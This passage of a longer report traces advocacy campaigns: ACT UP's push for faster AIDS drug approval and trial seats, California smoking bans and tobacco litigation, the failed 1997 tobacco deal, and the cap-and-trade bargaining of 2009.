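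Activists also wanted to help decide which trials took place. They complained that the researchers on the institute's committees kept funding large studies of drugs similar to AZT and neglected the infections that killed patients. After ACT UP members gatecrashed a meeting in late 1989, officials offered them a separate advisory group, but the activists refused to settle for that. On 21 May 1990 about 1,000 people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes Fauci's institute, and police arrested 82. The organisers tried to protect their relationship with Fauci. Peter Staley, one of the New York activists, suggested having dinner with him beforehand to tell him about the protest.

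Fauci eventually opened all the committee meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on a committee, over the objections of many researchers. Epstein notes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) that activists became full voting members. In return, Fauci wanted them to tone down their rhetoric.

### Backlash and division

ACT UP held its most notorious protest on 10 December 1989, between the Montreal conference and the NIH demonstration. Thousands gathered at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York to oppose Cardinal John O'Connor's stance on condoms and abortion. Some went inside and disrupted Mass, and one crumbled a communion wafer. Politicians, newspapers and some gay leaders condemned the protest.

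The outrage did not end ACT UP's access to health officials, since Fauci opened the committees after the cathedral protest. Scientists who needed patients for their trials had practical reasons to keep talking to activists, whatever churchgoers thought of them. The protest may have done more harm to public sympathy or to campaigns that needed votes, but the history of the drug trials is not enough to tell.

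Success with officials caused a more serious problem inside the movement. The Treatment and Data Committee, whose members were mostly men, met federal officials routinely, while ACT UP's Women's Caucus had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting. The caucus wanted trials to admit more women. It also wanted the government to change its definition of AIDS, which left out symptoms that only women had and so denied many of them disability benefits. In December 1990, at the end of a conference on women and HIV that the caucus had fought for, three women ran into committee members who were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

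Women in ACT UP then proposed a six-month halt to meetings with government officials. Harrington couldn't understand why part of the group would reject a seat that ACT UP had spent years demanding. In 1992 the core of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller organisation focused on research. Other chapters split in similar ways, often between members who wanted drugs as soon as possible and members who also wanted to tackle inequality in American health care.

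Critics could reasonably suspect co-optation. TAG accepted a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT, and arranged a $1 million grant from the company for community research. Staley said he would "take money from the devil" to save lives.

TAG's record is fairly good evidence against the charge that it had gone soft. In 1992 two of its members read every federal AIDS research grant and published a critique of the whole programme. Senator Edward Kennedy used their report as the basis for legislation to strengthen the NIH's Office of AIDS Research. TAG also attacked drug companies, and Harrington and Barr publicly challenged a leading researcher who had tried to make disappointing results look good.

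The critics had a stronger case about representation. In a survey of 413 New York members, 80% were men and 78% were white. Black and Latino patients made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the federal trials, so they needed advocates at least as much. As the leading activists became more expert, other members found it harder to follow or challenge them. The activists who won access stayed independent of officials but became less accountable to the people they spoke for.

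### Approval before proof

Wider access to trials didn't shorten them, and a trial that counted deaths could still take years. Activists therefore proposed using a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for a patient's health. The obvious candidate was the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. If a drug raised the count, the company could start selling it and finish proving its benefit later.

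The FDA's advisers endorsed CD4 counts in February 1991 and voted five to two that July to recommend ddI. In April 1992 the agency made the policy official as "accelerated approval". Companies had to run further trials, and the FDA could withdraw a drug that failed them. The first drug approved this way was ddC, for use with AZT. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard professor who voted against both drugs, warned that doctors might end up with many treatments and no way to tell which ones worked.

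Early results for ddI supported the policy, but two later studies gave Cotton's warning more weight. The European Concorde trial compared 877 people who took AZT before they had symptoms with 872 who were supposed to wait. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92% in the early group and 93% in the group told to wait. Almost a third of those told to wait had also started AZT early, which may have hidden a small benefit. In an American trial, 39% of patients on AZT and ddC together became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone. The difference was not statistically significant, although the combination had raised CD4 counts more.

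By 1994 activists were openly divided. Hoffmann-La Roche was seeking accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, based on one 24-week study. TAG wanted trials of up to 5,000 patients to find out whether the new drugs prevented illness and death, along with a separate programme for people who couldn't wait. It argued that early approval rewarded companies for producing more drugs as mediocre as AZT, and that some companies were not doing the follow-up studies they had promised.

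Project Inform organised other groups to defend accelerated approval. Supporters argued that without accelerated approval, small companies would abandon AIDS research because they couldn't afford long trials. More than forty activist groups spoke at an FDA meeting that September, and some from the Midwest and South said that the New York and San Francisco groups didn't represent them.

The FDA kept the policy and approved saquinavir in December 1995. Stronger protease inhibitors followed within months, and combinations that included them soon cut AIDS deaths sharply in rich countries. Many people would have died if the whole class had been delayed for long. But TAG's doubts about saquinavir itself were reasonable, because the body absorbed the original version poorly.

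Most of the recent evidence on accelerated approval concerns cancer, where companies now use it often. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a drug:

| Outcome | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| **Status** | |
| Later trials confirmed a benefit | 51 |
| Confirmation still pending | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 16 |
| **Effect on survival** | |
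| Evidence that patients lived longer | 27 |
| No evidence that patients lived longer | 30 |
| Unknown | 33 |

Fifty-one approvals were confirmed, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes that some confirmatory trials also rely on surrogate markers, so a drug can pass without being shown to extend life. It also credits accelerated approval with speeding up some transformative treatments, including pembrolizumab for lung cancer and melanoma.

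Withdrawing a drug can take years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 American cancer approvals withdrawn by August 2025. For the 23 that rested on trials with no comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs, so a long delay is a warning sign, much as TAG had feared.

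### How much was due to ACT UP

According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, ACT UP's confrontations led to regulatory changes that sped up drug approval by two years or more. But the FDA approved AZT at about the time ACT UP was founded, within two years of the first laboratory tests, so the agency could move fast for a promising AIDS drug without pressure from ACT UP.

The group also had powerful allies with different motives. The Heritage Foundation and *The Wall Street Journal* had long wanted to weaken the FDA, and conservatives called for the repeal of the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work. Drug companies stood to earn money sooner from early approval. Liberals such as Representative Henry Waxman, who normally sided with gay activists, worried about unsafe or useless drugs. Barr told Epstein that ACT UP's members were somewhat concerned about helping the deregulators,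 but not enough to stop.

The other sources of pressure varied from one reform to the next:

| Reform | Who or what else pushed for it |
|---|---|
| Wider use of unapproved drugs for dying patients, 1987 | The Reagan administration |
| Personal imports, 1988 | Smugglers and buyers clubs |
| Parallel track, 1989 | Project Inform; patients who broke trial rules |
| Committee seats, 1990 | Almost nobody; many researchers resisted |
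| Accelerated approval, 1992 | Project Inform, Vice President Quayle's deregulation council, underground sales of ddC |

ACT UP's claim to credit is weakest for accelerated approval, the reform with the widest effect today. San Francisco activists led the campaign for it, and some ACT UP members in New York worried that it would make good data harder to collect. The FDA also had a practical reason to approve the AIDS drug ddC quickly, since by one estimate as many as 10,000 people were already taking a bootleg version.

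The case for ACT UP's influence is much stronger on parallel track, which its members designed, and on the committee seats. Companies and free-market campaigners wanted fewer obstacles to selling drugs, and had no obvious reason to demand that patients help plan federal research. Patient involvement also spread beyond AIDS. *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* traces the FDA's later work with patients, including a formal programme for patient representatives in the 1990s, to the AIDS movement.

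## Local smoking bans and lawsuits against the tobacco industry

ACT UP had some leverage over health officials because researchers needed patients for their trials, but opponents of smoking had no such leverage over Congress, where tobacco companies had powerful allies. They made more progress in town councils from the late 1970s and in the courts from the mid-1990s.

The tobacco industry's strength in Washington was clear by 1965. A year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, Congress required a warning on cigarette packs but blocked state and local controls on cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation* argues that the companies gained more than they lost, partly because the warning let them tell juries that sick smokers had known the risk.

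### Why the companies lost in town councils

In the early 1970s small groups, many of them called Group Against Smoking Pollution, began to campaign for nonsmoking sections in public places. The big health charities gave them little help, because the charities saw smoking as a medical problem to treat one patient at a time. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), a history of the California campaign, reports that the American Heart Association even gave out cigarettes at its board meetings. Stanton Glantz was a leading campaigner, but the book also draws on tobacco companies' internal documents, which often support the campaigners' account.

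The industry took these small groups more seriously than the charities did. In 1978 a polling firm told tobacco companies that worry about other people's smoke was the "most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far. Earlier warnings had been only about harm to smokers, who could choose to take the risk.

Berkeley's city council voted 9–0 for smoking restrictions in April 1977. The campaigners, led by the lawyers Paul Loveday and Peter Hanauer, then took a bill to the state legislature, where it died in committee, and after that put a measure on the statewide ballot. The industry's polling found that 71% of voters would support the measure if it cost taxpayers $500,000, but only 41% if it cost $20 million. The industry then advertised a cost of $43 million. Almost half of that figure came from a consultant's report in which a square root error inflated the cost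 of "No Smoking" signs a thousandfold. Loveday and Glantz held press conferences to expose the mistake, but few reporters understood it. The campaigners lost that vote and another in 1980.

Campaigners then decided to work town by town. Council members often knew the residents who wanted an ordinance, but the industry's lobbyists were strangers to them. Ron Saldana, a lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, seldom testified at hearings. He explained that "I lose all credibility" once people know whom he represents. Campaigners could also concentrate on one town at a time, while the companies had to fight in many places at once. By 1991 the Tobacco Institute was involved in 45 local battles in California alone.

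The biggest test was in San Francisco, where the board of supervisors passed an ordinance in 1983 that gave nonsmokers the right to a smoke-free work area if they and their employer could not agree on another arrangement. Tobacco companies paid for a petition that forced a public vote. They campaigned through a committee called San Franciscans Against Government Intrusion, while supporters of the ordinance urged voters to tell the industry to "butt out" of the city. Voters upheld the ordinance by 1,259 votes.

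| Vote in California | Supporters spent | Industry spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, statewide smoking restrictions | $0.6 million | $6.4 million | Lost with 46% |
| 1980, milder statewide restrictions | $0.7 million | $2.7 million | Lost with 46% |
| 1983, San Francisco workplaces | About $0.125 million | More than $1 million | Won by 1,259 votes |
| 1988, statewide tobacco tax | $1.6 million | $21.4 million | Won with 58% |

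The industry won in 1980, when it outspent its opponents by about four to one, and lost in 1988, when it outspent them by about thirteen to one. Public opinion had changed in the meantime. Between 1978 and 1983, the share of people in the industry's polls who thought secondhand smoke was harmful rose from 49% to 59%, and the share who disapproved of the companies' campaign spending also rose. The campaigners did not need to match the industry's spending, but they did need enough money to tell voters who was paying for the other side.

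By October 1988, 289 American cities and counties had passed strong workplace smoking ordinances, 158 of them in California. Some local campaigns failed. In 1987 Beverly Hills banned smoking in restaurants, and a new restaurant association complained that business had fallen by 30%. After four months the council allowed smoking sections. Sales tax records later showed that restaurant revenue had risen slightly, and the association's president admitted that the tobacco industry had organised the association. Health groups had not challenged the 30% figure at the time.

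Samuels (1991) reviewed several Californian campaigns and concluded that health groups won when they committed serious time and money, and otherwise lost largely by default. This conclusion may overstate the value of effort, because groups probably tried harder in towns where they expected to win.

### Proposition 99

Gerald Meral, an environmentalist who wanted money for conservation, came up with the idea for a statewide tobacco tax. The nonsmokers' groups had already lost two statewide votes and declined to help run the campaign. Glantz told its organisers that they didn't "have a prayer of winning" and that the health department would never run a bold enough programme anyway.

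The legislature had blocked every tobacco tax increase since 1967, so the organisers took their proposal to the voters. To fund the campaign, they offered hospitals and doctors a large share of the tax revenue. An early version gave 47.5% to education and prevention, but the final version gave 20% to education and 45% to medical services. The hospitals paid what they had promised, but the California Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, contributed little after industry lobbyists worked to keep it out of the campaign.

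The industry's best advertisement showed an undercover police officer who warned that the tax would lead to smuggling and violent crime. Support for the tax fell from 72% to 58% in about six weeks. The organisers then discovered that the officer had a desk job and was a part-time actor who had played a killer in a Hollywood film. They sent the film clip to television stations across the state, and the industry withdrew the advertisement.

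Proposition 99 passed in November 1988 and added 25 cents to the price of a pack of cigarettes. California's spending on tobacco control went from almost nothing to more than $100 million a year. Some of the money paid for advertisements that attacked the tobacco industry directly, and some paid local health departments and community groups to promote ordinances. By 1993 local laws had made workplaces smoke-free for nearly two-thirds of the state's workers.

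The tax money then had to go through the same legislature that had blocked the tax. The health charities, which preferred negotiation, accepted some diversion of education money to medical services. By mid-1994 the diversions had reached $190 million. Environmental groups kept their 5% share throughout. Glantz and Balbach attribute this to those groups' willingness to confront politicians in public, though they note that the tobacco industry had no reason to target conservation money.

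California's adult smoking rate fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006, a drop of 38%, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*. The national rate fell by about a quarter over the same period, from roughly 28% to 21%, so much of California's decline would probably have happened without the programme.

In 2000 Caroline Fichtenberg and Glantz compared deaths from heart disease in California with deaths in the rest of the country, before and after the programme began. They estimated that California had 33,300 fewer heart deaths between 1989 and 1997 than expected from the earlier trend. The state's advantage grew more slowly after 1992, when officials cut the programme back, and the researchers estimated that this led to 8,300 additional deaths. The timing supports their conclusion that the programme saved lives, since both shifts in the trend followed changes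 in the programme's funding. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the tax from the effects of the advertisements and local bans, and other differences between California and the rest of the country might explain part of the gap.

*Evaluation of Cancer Deaths Attributable to Tobacco in California, 2014-2019* reports that cancer deaths due to smoking fell by 26% in California between 1979 and 2005, and by 9% elsewhere in the country. The programme can't account for all of that difference, because it started ten years into the period.

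### Preemption and the split over a state law

The companies responded to local ordinances by pursuing preemption. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, explained why: "We could never win at the local level" (quoted in Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, 2017). He said the companies' first priority had always been to move the issue to the federal level or, failing that, to the states.

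In November 1990 Philip Morris flew the speaker of California's lower house, Willie Brown, to New York for a secret meeting. Brown advised tobacco companies to seek a state law that preempted local smoking rules but looked comprehensive, and to give the impression that they opposed it. A bill like this was moving through the legislature in 1991 when health groups and the press received a leaked industry memo describing the plan. The resulting criticism killed the bill.

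Preemption was harder to resist when an ally proposed it. In 1992 Terry Friedman, a legislator who refused tobacco money, introduced a bill to ban smoking in every enclosed workplace in the state. The restaurant owners' association offered to support the bill if it replaced local ordinances, because its members wanted the same rules everywhere. Friedman agreed. The state branches of the cancer, heart and lung charities continued to back the bill, although their national organisations had advised affiliates to oppose any bill that included preemption. The state branches argued that towns would lose nothing, because no local rule could be stricter than a complete ban.

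Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which had grown out of the campaigns of 1978 and 1980, disagreed. It thought local debates changed people's minds about smoking in a way a state law would not. It also feared that the industry's allies would later weaken the ban but keep the preemption. Friedman added a clause to restore local powers if that happened, but the legislature's lawyers advised that the clause could not bind future legislators.

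The group's second fear came true in March 1994, when a Senate committee amended the bill to let restaurants ventilate instead of banning smoking and to preempt all future local ordinances. The charities then joined the opposition until Friedman got both changes removed. The governor signed the law in July.

Philip Morris had filed its own ballot measure in January, while the bill was still in the Senate. Proposition 188 would have replaced the new law and all local rules with weaker ones. The company's campaign presented the measure as a tough restriction on smoking, and in July the measure led 52% to 38%. The divided health groups reunited, told voters that Philip Morris had sponsored it, and defeated it in November.

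California's trade turned out well. Bars became smoke-free on 1 January 1998, which surprised Glantz. He had opposed the law because he doubted that the legislature would stand up to the industry. A state appeals court ruled that year that towns could still regulate smoking in places the law did not cover. But California's charities had held out for a strong law and were prepared to withdraw their support when the committee weakened it.

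Many other states combined preemption with weak restrictions full of exemptions. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) counted 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001. Those states had an average of 35 local ordinances each, compared with 81 in the others, but the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Smokers in states with preemption were significantly less likely to support smoke-free places. Mowery and colleagues suggest this is because people there missed the local debates and the experience of living under a ban. Low support could also have helped cause preemption, since legislators may find it easier to pass where smoking restrictions are unpopular.

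An Oregon study they cite is stronger evidence of harm. Oregon's law let towns keep existing strict ordinances but stopped other towns from passing new ones. Nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers in the towns without them had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies.

Preemption is also slow to undo. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking rules, and 12 states still had one at the end of 2011. More recently, states have applied preemption to the minimum age for buying tobacco. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that the number of states doing so rose from 19 to 26.

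### Three waves of lawsuits

According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, smokers began to sue in 1954, and the industry boasted for the next 40 years that it had never lost a case. In the first wave of lawsuits, which lasted into the 1960s, the companies argued that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused cancer and that they could not have foreseen the harm. They also contested every procedural step, which made the cases too expensive for most plaintiffs.

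A second wave of lawsuits began in the early 1980s. By then the danger was widely known, so the companies argued that smokers had chosen to accept it. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but it also found her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed some claims, such as fraud, but ruled that the federal labelling law blocked claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969. The family's lawyers had already spent far more than the original award, and the family dropped the case.

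Mississippi began the third wave in May 1994, when its attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover the money the state had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The argument that smokers had chosen to smoke, which had worked against smokers who sued, was much weaker against a state. States could also afford to keep going, partly because private law firms took on the work in return for a share of any winnings. By the start of 1998, 41 states had sued.

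New evidence about what the companies had known also helped the states. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal files from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. In a 1963 document, the company's top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". An anonymous sender mailed a set of the files to Glantz, whose university put them online in 1995 after the company failed to recover them in court.

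Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. He advised the Food and Drug Administration, gave evidence in the Mississippi case in 1995, and said on national television in 1996 that the company's former chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine. Wigand could testify about recent statements by the company's executives, which added to the decades-old internal documents in Williams's files.

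These leaks covered only part of the industry. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, used the state's lawsuit to force the companies to hand over millions more pages. When they settled in May 1998, he also required them to make the documents public, most of which would have stayed secret under a settlement for money alone.

### What the 1998 settlement did

Four states, including Mississippi and Minnesota, settled separately. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest tobacco companies in November 1998, after a broader national deal had failed in Congress. It had these main terms:

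- The companies would pay the states every year, forever. *A Complex Achievement* gives the expected total as $206 billion through 2025.
- They would stop using billboards and cartoons and accept other limits on marketing, especially to young people.
- They would close three industry organisations, including the Tobacco Institute.
- They would put their litigation documents online and pay for a new foundation to run anti-smoking campaigns.
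- The states would give up past and future claims for the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers could still sue, as the Public Health Law Center (2019) explains.

Smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement because the largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack when the agreement was signed. The settlement therefore worked much like a national tobacco tax. The annual payments to the states shrink when cigarette sales fall, which gives state treasurers a reason to worry about a rapid decline in smoking.

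The agreement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, and most of it went elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 states put about 30% of the money into health care, 23% into filling budget gaps and only 3.5% into tobacco control. California's campaigners had written the education programme's share into Proposition 99 and still had to defend it every year. The health groups had no comparable claim on the settlement money.

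The documents may have been as valuable as the payments. The public archive now holds about 14 million of them, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement*. The documents supplied evidence for new lawsuits, including a federal one under a law against organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court had already barred the government from claiming the companies' past profits, so Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. They appealed repeatedly, and the first statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

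Individual smokers also began to win lawsuits, though they seldom received as much as juries first awarded. A Los Angeles jury reasoned that only one in 28,000 Californians made ill by tobacco ever sued, so it multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000. It ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion, which the judge cut to $28 million.

### Why fewer Americans smoke

In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives an early estimate of 9.1% for 2025. Other products have replaced some of the cigarettes. Agaku (2026) found that 18.8% of adults still used a tobacco product, counting e-cigarettes.

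About 24% of adults smoked in 1998, so more than half of the fall came before the settlement. The rate dropped by a little over half a percentage point a year both before and after it. As a share of the remaining smokers, however, the annual decline roughly doubled, from 1.7% to 3.6%. The steady drop in percentage points suggests that the settlement made little difference, while the faster relative decline suggests that something sped up quitting. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the settlement from that of higher taxes and new smoking bans, which spread during the same years.

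The fall in sales from higher prices is probably the largest effect of the lawsuits that anyone can estimate with much confidence. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette use by about 4% in rich countries, although in 1986 the American Lung Association estimated that it would cut tobacco use by 14%. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so the 45-cent rise was about 20% and should have reduced sales by roughly 8%.

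Mowery and colleagues cite research, some of it by the tobacco industry, showing that under smoke-free laws more smokers try to quit, more succeed, and the rest smoke less. They consider the change in social attitudes one of the most important ways tobacco control works. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* attributes the decline in smoking to a combination of taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and help with quitting. States usually introduced several of these together, so researchers can't assign each a precise share.

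## Deals negotiated with industry: tobacco in 1997 and carbon limits in 2009

Two new threats led the tobacco companies to negotiate in the spring of 1997. Dozens of states were suing them, and the FDA had claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver nicotine. In April a federal judge in North Carolina upheld that claim, though not the agency's limits on advertising. In *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, President Clinton (1997) credited the FDA's rule and the court's decision with forcing the companies to bargain. Smokers' lawsuits had worried the companies much less. The New York Review of Books cites a count of 813 claims, none of which had made the companies pay damages.

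A decade later, environmental groups negotiated with large companies over a limit on carbon emissions. In both cases the negotiators settled terms with industry before the rest of their movement had agreed to them, and both deals failed in the Senate.

### The June 1997 proposal

On 3 April 1997 the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds secretly met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers, a lawyer with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, also attended. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), the negotiators, not the health groups, had chosen Myers to represent the public health community.

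The attorneys general announced a proposal on 20 June. Redhead and Burrows (2008), in *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, list these terms among others:

- The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and $15 billion a year after that.
- The FDA would gain clear authority over tobacco, and its marketing rules would become law. Billboards, vending machines and cartoon characters would go.
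- The companies would pay up to $2 billion a year in fines if underage smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten.
- The state lawsuits and all class actions, in which many smokers sue together, would end, and nobody could bring new ones.
- Smokers could still sue one at a time, but not for punitive damages over past conduct. The companies' total damages in any year could not exceed a third of that year's payment, or about $5 billion once payments reached their full level.

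The ban on class actions was valuable to the companies because few smokers could afford to sue alone. The FDA's new authority also had limits. Before ordering changes to cigarettes, the agency would have to hold trial-like hearings and show that each change would not create a black market. It would have to wait 12 years before proposing to remove nicotine.

The proposal needed an act of Congress because it would change federal law. At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker pointed out that the payments were tax deductible and that tobacco shares had risen on the news.

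### Opposition from other health advocates

Myers's critics also disagreed with each other. Stanton Glantz, the California campaigner, thought the companies would always beat health groups in Washington. His allies preferred local and state action and wanted lawsuits to bankrupt the industry. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, believed Congress could pass a good law but kept pressing for tougher terms and higher tobacco taxes.

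Some of the attacks were personal. One group picketed Myers's office with flyers calling him "wanted" for selling out public health, and suggested that his organisation expected to make millions from administering the settlement. The rumour persisted long after the organisation had promised to take none of the money. But Myers had also made mistakes. He did not keep important health advocates informed early on, which made them suspicious, and they got their information from Glantz's emails instead.

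### How the McCain bill grew and failed

Senator John McCain's committee approved a bill based on the proposal by 19 votes to 1, and President Clinton supported it, according to Publishers Weekly. The bill would have cost the companies $516 billion over 25 years, 40% more than they had agreed to pay in the original deal. It also set larger fines for missing the targets on underage smoking and gave the companies less protection from lawsuits. A Domestic Policy Council table from May 1998 shows that the latest draft capped their liability at $8 billion a year, while a rival amendment offered them no special protection.

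The companies had already given up their demand for broad immunity and were asking mainly for a predictable annual cap. They withdrew their support as the bill's price rose and the protection it offered them shrank. They then spent $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a huge tax increase to pay for more government.

The Senate debated the bill for four weeks. Senators argued about how to spend the money, how to compensate tobacco farmers and how much the states' lawyers should earn, and they added a tax cut for married couples. Nobody debated the FDA provisions. On 17 June 1998 the bill failed on two procedural votes.

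### Whether health advocates lost a good deal

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained activists, concluded in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* that the movement's leaders, "heroes all", "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". He thought they should have compromised and that some had become addicted to the fight. Pertschuk knew Myers well, and *Washington Monthly*'s reviewer describes the book as a vindication of Myers. The critics answer that no payment could justify protecting the companies from the people they had harmed.

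Later events give each side some support:

| | June 1997 proposal | McCain bill, 1998 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments over 25 years** | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | About $246 billion, from settlements with all 50 states |
| **Lawsuits** | No class actions; damages capped at a third of the annual payment | Damages capped at $8 billion a year in the May draft | No ban on class actions and no cap |
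| **FDA authority** | Yes, with a 12-year wait before removing nicotine | Yes, under a new legal standard | From 2009, without power to remove all nicotine |
| **Fines for missing youth smoking targets** | Yes | Yes, larger | None |

The critics were right that the states could get a settlement without giving up other people's right to sue. By 2007, smokers were bringing class actions over fraud and "light" cigarettes (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The 1997 deal would have banned such class actions. But the lawsuits never bankrupted the industry.

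Pertschuk was right that the movement gave up a lot. The companies paid the states about a third less than they had offered in 1997. Larger payments would presumably have raised prices and cut smoking further. The FDA also went without authority over tobacco for years. In August 1998, two months after the McCain bill failed, an appeals court overturned the ruling that had upheld the agency's power, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, existing law would force it to ban them, which Congress clearly did not want.

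Rejecting the deal was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. In 1997 and early 1998 the FDA was winning in court, so Koop and Kessler could think the companies were offering a power the agency already had, with extra restrictions attached. But they underestimated the risk that the agency would lose that power.

It is also unclear how much the critics contributed to the bill's defeat. They made it harder for senators to vote for limits on lawsuits, and the companies would not accept a bill without those limits. But the industry's advertising and the Senate's quarrels over taxes and lawyers' fees might have defeated the bill even if every health group had backed Myers.

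### The law that Philip Morris supported

Philip Morris changed its approach after the 1997 talks. Michael Szymanczyk, who became its chief executive late that year, argued that the company was "out of alignment" with society, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. In later negotiations, legislators tried to satisfy both the company and the health groups, and in June 2009 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco.

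The law allows the FDA to restrict marketing, set standards for cigarettes and order lower nicotine levels, but not to reduce nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes. It also let states regulate tobacco advertising, which Congress had prevented since 1965, but barred them from setting their own product standards. Unlike the 1997 proposal, it did not limit lawsuits, so the advocates who had refused to trade away the right to sue did better on that point by waiting.

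Glantz and two colleagues still objected, arguing in *Compromise or Capitulation* that regulation suited Philip Morris because it tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led, and because "FDA regulated" sounds reassuring. The law gave two manufacturers' representatives and a tobacco grower non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. It also exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings, although about 70% of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans contained it.

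Their most useful criticism is that the health groups did not seek better terms once their position improved. The groups had negotiated the basic terms several years earlier, when they expected Republicans to control the government for a long time. By 2009 the Democrats held the White House and Congress, and the courts had found that the companies broke racketeering law. In this way, a long negotiation can leave a movement committed to a compromise it no longer needs.

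### The US Climate Action Partnership

Environmental groups had a successful deal to copy. In 1990 Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, worked with an electricity executive and the first President Bush's White House on a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain. Emissions fell further, and at lower cost, than expected. The system was a form of cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies must hold a permit for each ton they emit, and can buy and sell permits.

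In January 2007, Krupp's group and several others, including the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy, launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) with the heads of more than two dozen large companies. Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Each major member paid $100,000 a year and had to send its chief executive to the negotiations. In January 2009, USCAP published a detailed plan for an economy-wide carbon cap.

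The partnership's strategy depended on Republican votes, because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote against any carbon limit. The companies were supposed to win those Republican votes, as Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains. Separate advertising campaigns were meant to persuade the public.

### Permits as a way to win votes

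In 2009 Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, who had sponsored the nuclear freeze resolution in the 1980s, introduced a bill along these lines. It would have cut covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The burden would have varied widely between states. Generating the same amount of electricity released more than six times as much carbon dioxide in Indiana, which relied on coal, as in Washington state, which had plentiful hydropower.

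Waxman won over coal-state Democrats by giving their industries free permits. Scientific American's *Why the Right to Emit Carbon Dioxide Is Given Away* reports forecasts that the permits for 2016 alone would be worth $80 billion to $108 billion. The electricity industry would get 35% of the permits, and manufacturers exposed to foreign competition would get about 14%. Another 15% would go to help low- and moderate-income households.

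Free permits would not weaken the cap. Suppose a permit sells for $15 and a power company gets one free. Emitting a ton uses up a permit the company could have sold, so the ton still costs it $15, and it should make any cut that costs less than $15 a ton. The economist Robert Stavins, in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap-and-trade*, uses this argument to defend the bargaining as a way to build support without harming the environment. A carbon tax, by contrast, usually gains supporters through exemptions, which do weaken it. Stavins makes an exception for permits tied to a company's current output, which the bill gave to some coal plants and manufacturers, because they reward companies for producing more.

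Critics called the bill a giveaway to corporations. Stavins calculated that about 83% of the permits' value up to 2050 would go to consumers and public purposes, and 17% to private industry. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that households would receive only about 31% of the value in 2020. The figures cover different periods and count different things. Stavins included spending on forests and clean energy in his 83%, and treated all the permits given to local utilities as help for consumers, though utilities serve businesses too.

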